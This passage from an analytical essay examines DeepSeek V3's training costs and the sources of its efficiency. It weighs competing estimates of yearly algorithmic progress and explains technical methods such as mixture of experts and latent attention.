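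Amodei rejects the scarcity argument. He wrote that DeepSeek's engineers "were not substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies" and that export controls were not the main cause of their innovations. He relied on reports that the company had about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, but admitted that he could not be certain of that number. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* gives the same estimate. Brookings may have had its own interests, since its disclosed donors include Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, though it describes their gifts as unrestricted.

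Liang's statements contradict Amodei on the shortage. In the July 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, six months before the argument began, he said that a lack of money had never held DeepSeek back and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more capability from limited resources. He was apparently blunter at the 2026 investor meeting. Zhang's article for the Chinese news service Yicai, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, quotes minutes in which Liang attributed every gap with the United States, including those in talent and model capability, to computing power. Neither he nor the company has confirmed the minutes, and a founder who is raising money has an obvious reason to stress that he needs more chips.

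None of this proves that the shortage caused the efficiency. Liang called the bans a problem, which suggests he saw them as a hindrance. He came closest to the Brookings argument in The Low Down's transcript, where he explained American companies' weakness on cost by saying that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability".

Other parts of the 2024 interview count against the argument. DeepSeek's Chinese competitors faced the same export controls, yet according to the interviewer, most of them copied the design of Meta's Llama models and built products on top. If scarcity were enough to drive innovation, they should all have been inventing new architectures. Liang blamed a lack of confidence and of knowledge about how to organise talented people. He also estimated that China's best laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the world's best for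 the same result, with a factor of two for model design and training methods and another two for data. If efficiency improves 4x a year, that gap equals about a year of progress. Liang was the person best placed to notice an efficiency advantage, and after almost two years of controls he thought Chinese laboratories were well behind.

In the 2026 minutes, however, DeepSeek says it is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies but gets comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. If efficiency improves 4x a year, a lag of 12 to 18 months would account for a saving of 4x to 8x, so a 20x saving, if real, would be 2.5 to 5 times better than the trend. That would be the best evidence yet that scarcity leads to greater efficiency. But the minutes are unconfirmed, and it is unclear from Zhang's article whether the twentieth refers to single training runs or to all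 of each company's computing.

The chip shortage plausibly influenced which savings DeepSeek looked for and how hard it looked, but it is much less clear that the shortage produced savings that well-supplied companies would have missed. Either way, scarcity is an odd reason to call efficiency shifts unforeseeable. The United States announced its chip controls in 2022, so a forecaster who believed that scarcity fosters innovation could have spent the next two years watching Chinese laboratories for this kind of result.

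## The view that the efficiency trend is too unstable to extend

Even a forecaster who had watched Chinese laboratories in 2024 would have needed to estimate how much less compute a given capability should take after a year. Amodei guessed 4x. People who hold the third view agree that the yearly gain is large, but they don't trust any particular figure enough to extend it. Efficiency is harder to measure than the number of components on a chip, which Moore could count. Researchers have to infer it from models that differ in size, data, date and maker, often without knowing how much compute went into them.

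Many forecasts nevertheless assume that efficiency improves at a steady exponential rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the yearly gains from hardware (1.5x), investment (2.5x) and better algorithms, and concludes that effective compute grows about 10x a year. This implies that algorithms contribute about 2.7x. The same paper cites an estimate of 6x for recent models, which would raise the total to more than 20x.

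### Two ways to measure the rate

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a capability level, finds the models that reached it, and draws a line on a graph of the lowest training compute so far against release date. If the lowest was 10^24 FLOP one year and 10^23 the next, the efficiency gain is 10x a year.

This requires few assumptions, but each line usually passes through only a handful of models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to an implausible 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. The two companies worked differently, and a month is far too short to separate that difference from progress across the field.

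The other method is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 of how well models predicted two standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Epoch AI's 3x figure for pre-training comes from this study.

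Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, needed a measure that would also work for recent models, which quickly reach the top of any single test. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale, and then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models of different sizes trained in the same way, and only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with about one-sixth of the compute needed the year before, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

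The estimated rate is very sensitive to k. A low k means that compute adds little capability, so better methods must explain more of the improvement and the estimated rate is higher. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of about 4x a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20x. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

### Why the estimates disagree

In February 2026, Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, compared these results with two others from 2025 in an Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fitted a statistical model and got 3x. Scher drew lines through recent models and got between 16x and about 60x, depending on how he averaged them. Ho's best guess, with all training included, is 10x. The table's intervals for the 2024 paper, Scher, and Whitfill and his co-authors come from Ho's essay.

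| Estimate | Method and coverage | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Mainly statistical; pre-training | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical; mostly pre-training | 6x | 1x to 50x (across Llama families) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical; mostly pre-training | 3x | 2x to 40x (95% interval) |
| Scher, 2025 | Lines; catching up with existing models | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x (80% interval around an overall guess of 20x) |
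| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement; all training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80% interval) |

The 2024 paper originally gave a much narrower interval, a halving time of 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a gain of 1.8x to 5.3x a year. The upper end rose to 64x only when researchers recalculated the interval with updated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives 2x to 6x, citing a 2024 study, so someone who read only that report would think researchers knew the rate fairly well.

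Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher's lines show how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. Unlike a company trying to do something for the first time, these developers know it can be done, may have read how others did it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate because a distilled model's compute total doesn't include the compute used to produce the larger model it learned from.

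Post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reasoning training, accounts for some of the rest. The 2024 paper excludes it. The later estimates include some of its benefits, but developers publish very little about how much compute it takes. Epoch AI's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a 10x gain on benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A forecaster who spread that gain over one year would get a much higher annual rate than one who spread it over five.

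Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much for ordinary use, which makes estimates based on benchmark scores too high. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, because some of the gains carry over to other tasks.

A deeper problem with the statistical method is that the 2024 paper assumed all companies' methods were equally good at any given date. Ho now calls that clearly false. Whitfill argued that the assumption could make the estimate too high or too low, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a study of models without reasoning training, suggests that one developer might need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability, while improvements shared across the field raised efficiency by only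 7.5x over the whole period studied. V3's 11x saving compared with Llama 3.1 405B is well within that 61x range.

The choice of rate can also change whether V3 counts as ahead of the trend. If a full year separated the two models, the saving was about level with Ho's 10x and behind Scher's 16x. Over the five months between their releases, however, even a rate of 60x a year implies a saving of only 5.5x, less than V3 achieved. The catch-up rate is arguably the right one for this comparison, since V3 reached a level that other models had already reached, but it is also the most uncertain.

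The existence of the trend is well supported, because quite different kinds of evidence give rates of a few times a year. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with its much later gpt-oss-20b, which used the same amount of training compute and scored far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The comparison implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several estimates. In one, the compute required for image recognition halved every 9 months (2.5x a year). Another, based on the price of running open models, is 3.2x a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. These sources have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. They support Ho's description of the rate as "several times a year", but they don't justify choosing 3x over 6x.

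### A few methods that work better at scale

Even a precise average rate of past efficiency gains would be a poor guide to future ones if nobody knew what caused them. The 2024 paper's estimate implies that pre-training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible.

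They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or reverse one component of a model to see how much worse it gets. They took a small modern Transformer and replaced newer parts, such as the method for encoding word order and the optimiser (which adjusts the model's weights during training), with older versions. They measured how much extra compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Most of the replacements each raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

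The researchers multiplied the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older design with the Transformer, and got 21.7x. When they compared the old and new designs directly, the gain was only 7.9x. Improvements evidently overlap, so a forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers will get too high a total. After the researchers included other papers' estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenisers, which split text into tokens, the total was about 76x, far below 22,000x.

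#### The LSTM and the Transformer

The missing gains might appear only in larger models. To test this, the researchers trained Transformers and LSTMs ranging from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, far fewer than V3's 671 billion. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text one token at a time, was the standard design for language models before the Transformer.

Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. The researchers estimated this part at 1.9 and subtracted it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the better loss of 2.5. The Transformer's advantage is therefore scale-dependent, meaning that its size changes with the amount of training compute.

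The compute gap between the two designs widens because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. In the fitted curves, the remaining loss is proportional to compute^-0.093 for the Transformer and compute^-0.067 for the LSTM. Cutting it from 3.4 to 2.5 takes (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093), or about 27 times, more compute with a Transformer and (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 98 times, more with an LSTM. The gap therefore grows by 98/27, or 3.6x, from 7.9x to about 29x. It keeps growing as models improve, although neither design has changed.

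The researchers also built a "retro" Transformer without several of the improvements made since 2017. Its loss fell almost as steeply as the modern version's, so those improvements gave about the same small benefit at every size tested.

#### Dividing compute between model and data

The second large scale-dependent gain came from correcting how developers split a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, found that the two should grow about equally, so the same tenfold increase would mean roughly 3.2 times as much of each.

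The difference hardly mattered at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but it grew as companies trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from published formulas rather than measuring it by training models. They assumed that developers had followed first one rule and then the other, but for many models nobody has confirmed this.

#### The reconstructed total

The team extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which it took as the size of a typical large training run in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers makes training 352x more efficient, correcting the balance between parameters and training text contributes another 3.7x, and everything else contributes 2.6x. The combined gain is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023.

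The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply (10x counts as half of 100x). The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 paper's 22,000x. The researchers suggest that better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations or errors in their extrapolation could explain the difference.

These figures come from the current version of the paper. Epoch AI's essay quotes an earlier version, in which the Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3x to 26x across the tested range and the total exceeded 20,000x. That total was for about 10^23 FLOP, so at least part of the difference comes from extending the curves further. Both versions reach the same main conclusion.

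### A rate that depends on the starting point

Efficiency gains that depend on scale make a yearly rate hard to measure. For example, a company might replace an old design with a new one, make no further improvements, and train a model with ten times as much compute each year. If the new design is 10 times as efficient as the old one at the first size, 20 times at the second and 40 times at the third, the measured gain doubles each year even though the design hasn't changed.

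The company uses the same methods throughout, so its efficiency doesn't improve relative to the new design, even though it doubles every year relative to the old one. Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with the new design helps a forecaster who wants to know whether next year's methods will be better than this year's.

Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with realistic figures. They consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design. Efficiency grows about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary dense Transformers, where the advantage stays at 2x. A trend measured from 2012 could therefore continue smoothly for years after researchers had stopped finding anything new.

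This weakens the comparison between Amodei's forecast and Moore's law. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the past trend came from companies applying more and more compute to two old discoveries rather than from a steady supply of new ones, and the trend was smooth because their budgets grew steadily. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1x a year.

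DeepSeek V3's training run was small compared with its rivals', but it was large enough to benefit from methods that improve with scale, so its large savings are not a counterexample. It used roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 200 times the 2023 level in the paper's reconstruction.

V3's main saving, from mixture of experts, may even have been one that grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant 2x gain, based on other papers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies that found larger gains, which grew with compute. One estimated 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20. These estimates conflict, but if the gain does grow with compute, small experiments would have understated how much the design could save V3.

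### How far the small experiments can be trusted

The weakest point in this account is that its experiments were far smaller than the training runs its conclusion covers. Epoch AI noted that the earlier version used LSTM runs below 10^17 FLOP to draw conclusions about runs at 10^23 FLOP, and called this "heroically extrapolating". The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

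A small error in a curve's slope becomes a very large error when the curve is extended that far. The researchers varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% in each direction, holding the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. That range includes the 2024 paper's 22,000x, so the study can't show that the older total was wrong. The division of the gains held up better, since the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total throughout.

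The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers well, while the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. The team admits that settings can change such comparisons a lot. For example, people long thought SGD, a simple optimiser, was much worse for Transformers than the usual one, until a recent study nearly closed the gap by tuning SGD.

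The study's coverage ends in 2023, before reasoning training, and it includes no experiments on data. It is good evidence that scale can produce an apparent efficiency trend, but much weaker evidence of how much of the real trend scale produced.

### Better data as the other explanation

Ho finds the scale argument persuasive but incomplete. He points out that GPT-2 and V3 came out almost six years apart, which at 10x a year implies a million-fold gain in efficiency. Yet their designs don't look different enough to explain anything close to that. He suspects that most of the gain came from better data, as the researcher Beren Millidge believes. Millidge argues that developers have moved from messy web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic (AI-written) text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well.

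Distillation can produce especially large apparent savings in compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the BERT model while using about 3% of its training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute needed to train BERT first. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to copy a capability, but not the compute needed to reach a new one. Epoch AI suggests distillation may help explain how DeepSeek got close to o1 within months.

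Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested ordinary improvements in data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models with different combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data or the reverse, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

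At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a 12x gain and the newer recipes gave 3.7x. Changing both gave about 15x over six years (1.57x a year). Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44x, about three times as much, so the improvements overlapped here too.

This contradicts Gundlach and colleagues less than it may seem to. Patel and Han's oldest recipe was GPT-2's, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the move to Transformers, the largest gain Gundlach and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues kept the data fixed, so they didn't measure gains from better data. Scale could have mattered most in the 2010s and data since then.

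Data may also better explain recent progress. Ho observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This improvement is hard to attribute to methods that need more compute to be effective. Reasoning training is another possible explanation, but neither experiment covers it.

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, provides a rough check. By his figures, it costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a drop of about 600x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that 6x of this came from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from using the hardware better and 8x from data. Without the cheaper hardware, the total is 100x, or 1.9x a year. The paper's breakdown is a guess, but it shows how a large fall in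 cost can be consistent with a fairly modest yearly gain.

Patel and Han's 1.57x is about half the 2024 paper's rate. They attribute the difference partly to the small size of their models, and they didn't test synthetic data or newly collected expert writing. They warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text without losing much. Forethought cites a study that found filtering helped small training runs but became harmful with enough compute. If that holds generally, filtered data helps less with scale while the Transformer helps more, so forecasters can't apply either figure from a small model to a large one.

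### If compute growth slows

These explanations matter most for forecasts in which growth in training compute slows. That might happen because companies run short of money, chips or electricity, or because governments limit the size of training runs. *From AGI to ASI* puts growth in effective compute at 10x a year. If investment stopped growing and the other two factors continued, effective compute would still grow 4x a year. But if most efficiency gains come from using old methods at larger scale, those gains would slow too, and 4x would be too high.

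Forethought uses the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to illustrate how large this effect could be. The reconstructed efficiency gain was 21,400x with the historical growth in compute, but it would have been only 155x had compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that 155x came from the one-time switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

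Slower growth in compute could also make new methods harder to find. Researchers usually test ideas on small models first. If an idea brings a 1.1x gain in a small model and 10x in a large one, they could easily decide it isn't worth pursuing. If it makes small models slightly worse, they would probably never test it on a large one.

The effect could also run the other way. Forethought points out that if each new scale of training makes different methods worthwhile, we can infer little from past rates about how many remain to be found at today's scale. Researchers have had little time to explore what works at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, and might make quick progress there even if the largest training runs stopped growing. This is a reason to widen the estimate in both directions rather than to lower it.

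If data explains more of the trend, slower compute growth would matter less, at least for a while, because developers could keep improving their training text on a fixed budget. But most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting the best parts of a fixed archive are limited. Further progress would depend on new or synthetic text, whose value Patel and Han did not measure.

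The consequences would also differ between the most capable models and cheaper ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes progress among the most capable models mainly to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covers, and finds that better methods mattered most for smaller models. Slower growth in compute could therefore delay new capabilities while existing ones continued to get cheaper. DeepSeek-V3 made existing capabilities cheaper, and models like it could keep appearing even if progress among the most capable models had slowed.

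Past data can't show how large the slowdown would be. Training compute rose year after year for more than a decade, so a trend that depends on compute looks almost the same as one that depends on time. Forecasters could clearly tell the two apart only if compute stopped growing for a few years, which is when they would most need to know the difference.

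## What DeepSeek's training cost and where the savings came from

To judge whether V3 was ahead of the trend, a forecaster needs to know how much compute DeepSeek used, what its $5.6 million paid for, and which methods made the model cheap to train. DeepSeek published enough detail for outsiders to check the compute fairly well. Its total spending is much harder to check because it has published costs only for its final training runs.

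### The $5.576 million training run

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the work into three stages and prices every chip hour at $2.

| Stage | H800 chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Each trillion tokens of pre-training took 180,000 chip hours, or 3.7 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days. The $2 per chip hour is an assumed rental price, so the total is an estimate of what the chip time was worth, not a record of what anyone paid.

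Training compute is commonly estimated as 6 × active parameters × tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Predicting the next token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, takes about four more. For V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

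Dividing these operations by the pre-training hours gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. The chips would have had to run implausibly slowly for the true number of hours to be much higher, or implausibly fast for it to be much lower.

Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, made a similar check starting from the shape of the network. His formula for an ordinary Transformer is

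operations per token = L × (36d² + 6nd).

Here L is the number of layers (61 in V3), d is how many numbers represent each token inside the model (7,168), and n is the length of the text in tokens. The first term covers computation with the parameters. The second covers comparisons between tokens, which take more computation as the text gets longer. Press calculated 2.9 × 10^24 operations, about 2.5 million chip hours and $2.9 million. He called the agreement with DeepSeek's figures remarkably good, apart from the price per operation.

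The agreement is partly luck, because two errors in Press's estimate partly offset each other. He assumed that DeepSeek did most of the training on texts of 32,000 tokens, but pre-training used texts of about 4,000, which makes the second term much smaller. He also counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while the rule with the 6 counts them as two. Correcting both gives about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At his assumed speed of 300 trillion operations a second, that would take 3.4 million chip hours, roughly a quarter more than DeepSeek reported for pre-training, which is still fairly close for such a simple formula.

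Most of the gap in dollars exists because Press counted mainly the cost of buying the chips. He assumed $10,000 a year for each chip, or $1.14 an hour, and noted that running costs could add another 50% to 100%. That would bring the price to between $1.71 and $2.28 an hour, and DeepSeek's $2 is near the middle of that range.

Press concluded that V3 follows the known scaling laws. He is right about cost, because a network with this many active parameters, trained on this much text, should cost about what DeepSeek reported. But his formula doesn't predict model quality, and V3 was surprising because it was so good for its cost.

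### What the headline figure leaves out

The $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments, salaries, and the work of preparing the training data, which included having human annotators check some of the post-training examples.

The V3 report gives some idea of how large the experiments were. DeepSeek tested two of its methods by training pairs of models, one with the method and one without, at two sizes. The larger models had about 229 billion parameters, 20.9 billion of them active, and each trained on more than 500 billion tokens. DeepSeek also tested 8-bit arithmetic on two model sizes with about a trillion tokens. By the rule above, these experiments used roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth as much as the final run. The full amount must be higher, because these are only the tests that DeepSeek published in detail.

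Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, guesses that the pre-training experiments used two to four times the compute of the final run. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would add $11 million to $22 million. He bases this on language model developers' usual practice of running many small experiments, perhaps thousands, to limit the time wasted on large models that fail. Lambert and his colleagues fine-tuned about 1,000 models before they settled on the method for Tülu 3, a much smaller project.

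The V3 paper has 139 technical authors, and Interconnects suggests that employing them could easily cost more than $10 million a year. It puts DeepSeek's total costs closer to $500 million a year, but acknowledges limited knowledge of the costs of doing business in China.

#### DeepSeek's chips

A company that wanted to repeat the V3 run without renting chips would need to buy them. Interconnects gives the market price of an H100 as $30,000, so a cluster of 2,048 would cost about $61 million, eleven times the headline figure. Counting only the chip hours the run used is reasonable for a single model, because DeepSeek could use its cluster for other work afterwards.

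Estimates of DeepSeek's whole stock of chips are much larger. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s, and some H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell in China at the time. DeepSeek shared the chips with its owner, High-Flyer, which had also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate.

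These estimates come from one firm's commercial model, so outsiders can't easily check them. SemiAnalysis was confident only that spending on hardware was well above $500 million. Interconnects mentions estimates equivalent to between 20,000 and 50,000 A100 chips. Since an H100 is much more powerful than an A100, even the top of that range implies less computing power than SemiAnalysis's figure. DeepSeek's papers confirm that it used 2,048 H800s for V3 and some A100s for research, but don't give a total.

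If SemiAnalysis is right, the V3 run used about 4% of the chips available to DeepSeek. The company could therefore have trained V3 cheaply while spending far more overall. SemiAnalysis compared quoting the $6 million as the cost of V3 to quoting one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product.

The comparisons with other models still hold, as long as both figures count the same thing. Meta's chip hours for Llama 3.1 405B are also training hours, and Amodei's "a few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a training cost. SemiAnalysis pointed out that Anthropic would hardly have needed to raise billions of dollars if that had been its only cost. In January 2025, many people mistakenly compared the cost of V3's final run with another company's annual budget or the price of its data centres, which made DeepSeek look hundreds of times more efficient than its rivals.

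### What R1's $294,000 covers

DeepSeek did not give R1's cost when it released the model. SemiAnalysis wrote at the time that this was no accident, since the number would show that DeepSeek had more chips than its story suggested. The number came out on 17 September 2025, when the journal Nature published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025). The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* itemises it, again at $2 an hour:

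| Work | H800 chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. It counted R1-Zero's training in the cost because it needed that model to make R1. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. The researchers therefore had people and other models rewrite some of its correct solutions in a more natural style, and used the results to start R1's training.

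The $294,000 doesn't include the cost of V3's base model, trial runs with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s, or the pay of the annotators who rewrote and checked the reasoning. The trial runs may have been expensive, but DeepSeek hasn't said how long they took.

If the figures are accurate, R1's reasoning training used about 5% as many chip hours as V3's training. SemiAnalysis was probably wrong, then, that the final runs needed an embarrassingly large amount of compute, though it may have been right about the work that led to them. The low figure also fits Amodei's view that reasoning training was still at an early stage of scaling.

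### How V3 saved compute, memory and time

V3's savings are of three kinds. Some reduce the number of operations, which lowers training compute. Others let the chips finish the same operations sooner, which lowers the cost of training but not the FLOP count. The rest make the model cheaper to run after training.

| Method | Main saving | Evidence in the V3 report |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Fewer operations in training and inference | No direct test |
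| Balancing experts with a bias | A better model for the same training compute | Tests at several sizes |
| Latent attention | Less memory in inference | No direct test |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Less chip time and memory in training | Test of accuracy at two sizes |
| Overlapping communication and computation | Less chip time in training | Calculated waiting times |
| Predicting two tokens at once | A better model, and faster inference | Tests at two sizes |

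#### Mixture of experts

In each layer of a Transformer, attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. V3 replaces this network with 257 smaller ones, called experts, in all but the first three of its 61 layers.

One expert is shared and processes every token. V3 scores each of the other 256 experts on how well it suits the token and picks the eight with the highest scores. It then adds their outputs, weighted by score, to the shared expert's output. Each token therefore uses nine of the 257 experts in a layer, or 3.5%. Each token uses a larger share of the whole model, 5.5%, because it also uses the attention parts and the first three layers.

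A dense model with all 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as many operations per token as V3. This ratio overstates the efficiency gain, because the dense model would probably also perform better. Measuring the gain would require training a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same data and comparing the compute each needs to reach the same quality. DeepSeek did not publish this test for V3, but said its earlier V2 model had already validated the design.

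The report does contain a rough substitute, a comparison of V3's base model with Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5 used 72 billion parameters for each of 18 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.4 times V3's compute. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 still did better on most benchmarks, including MATH (61.6% against 54.4%) and MMLU (87.1% against 85.0%).

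The two models had different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts, but it does help in judging how unusual V3 was. V3's saving was about 11x against Llama 3.1 405B and 2.4x against Qwen, which it somewhat outperformed. A forecaster who had compared V3 with Qwen would have found V3 impressive but much less shocking.

The design also reduces the operations needed for inference, but all 671 billion parameters must stay in memory because different tokens use different experts. DeepSeek's smallest recommended setup for producing answers has 320 chips. The company acknowledged that this might burden small teams, so the savings are greatest for a company that serves many users at once.

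#### Keeping the experts busy

A mixture-of-experts model works badly if it sends most of its input to the same few experts. Those experts get most of the training while the others learn little, and the chips that hold the overused experts fall behind while other chips sit idle.

The usual way to keep a model from using its experts unevenly is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use during training. A strong penalty makes the model worse because it conflicts with the main goal of predicting text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number that it added to the expert's score only when choosing the top eight. After each training step, it lowered the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raised that of underused ones by the same amount.

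Suppose an overloaded expert scores 0.50 for a token and an underused one scores 0.49, with only the eighth place left to fill. The gap shrinks by 0.002 with each step, so after six steps the underused expert is chosen instead. The model still uses the original 0.49 to weight that expert's output, so the correction changes which expert is chosen without distorting the result.

DeepSeek tested this by training otherwise identical models with either the old penalty or the new bias. At the larger size, the bias raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7% to 74.5%, and on the coding test HumanEval from 40.2% to 46.3%. The MMLU score fell slightly, from 68.3% to 67.2%.

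A further experiment suggests that the improvement came from balancing the experts across a whole batch of texts, as the bias does, rather than from dropping the penalty. The old method balanced them within each text, which left them less free to specialise. When DeepSeek kept a penalty but applied it to the whole batch, a model with a billion parameters reached a loss of 2.253, the same as with the bias, compared with 2.258 for the old method. V3 also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

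These are modest improvements of the kind Amodei describes as routine.

#### Latent attention and the KV cache

A language model generates each new token of its answer using all the earlier tokens. For each earlier token, the KV cache stores a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on.

V3 has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. For each token, each head uses a key and a value of 128 numbers each, so standard attention would store 2 × 128 × 128, or 32,768, numbers per token in each layer. Latent attention compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one list of 512 numbers. V3 stores this list along with 64 numbers that carry information about the token's position, 576 in total, and reconstructs the keys and values as needed.

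The cache is therefore 57 times smaller. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 128,000-token text would take up about 9 gigabytes instead of 512. SemiAnalysis gives a smaller reduction of about 93.3%, or 15x, probably because it uses a different baseline.

The smaller cache matters most for inference, because it lets each chip handle more users or longer conversations. SemiAnalysis credits it with much of the fall in DeepSeek's prices, but also suspects that DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain market share, in which case the lower prices overstate the technical gain. Training benefits much less, because the model processes a whole text at once instead of building up a cache token by token. DeepSeek also compressed the queries, another part of attention, to save memory in training.

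The report includes no comparison between latent and standard attention. DeepSeek again relied on V2 for evidence that the compression doesn't hurt quality.

#### 8-bit arithmetic

Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed and also saves memory. But an 8-bit number can take at most 256 values. Before converting a set of numbers, the software scales them so that the largest one fits. If the largest number is far larger than the rest, the others end up close to zero and lose most of their detail.

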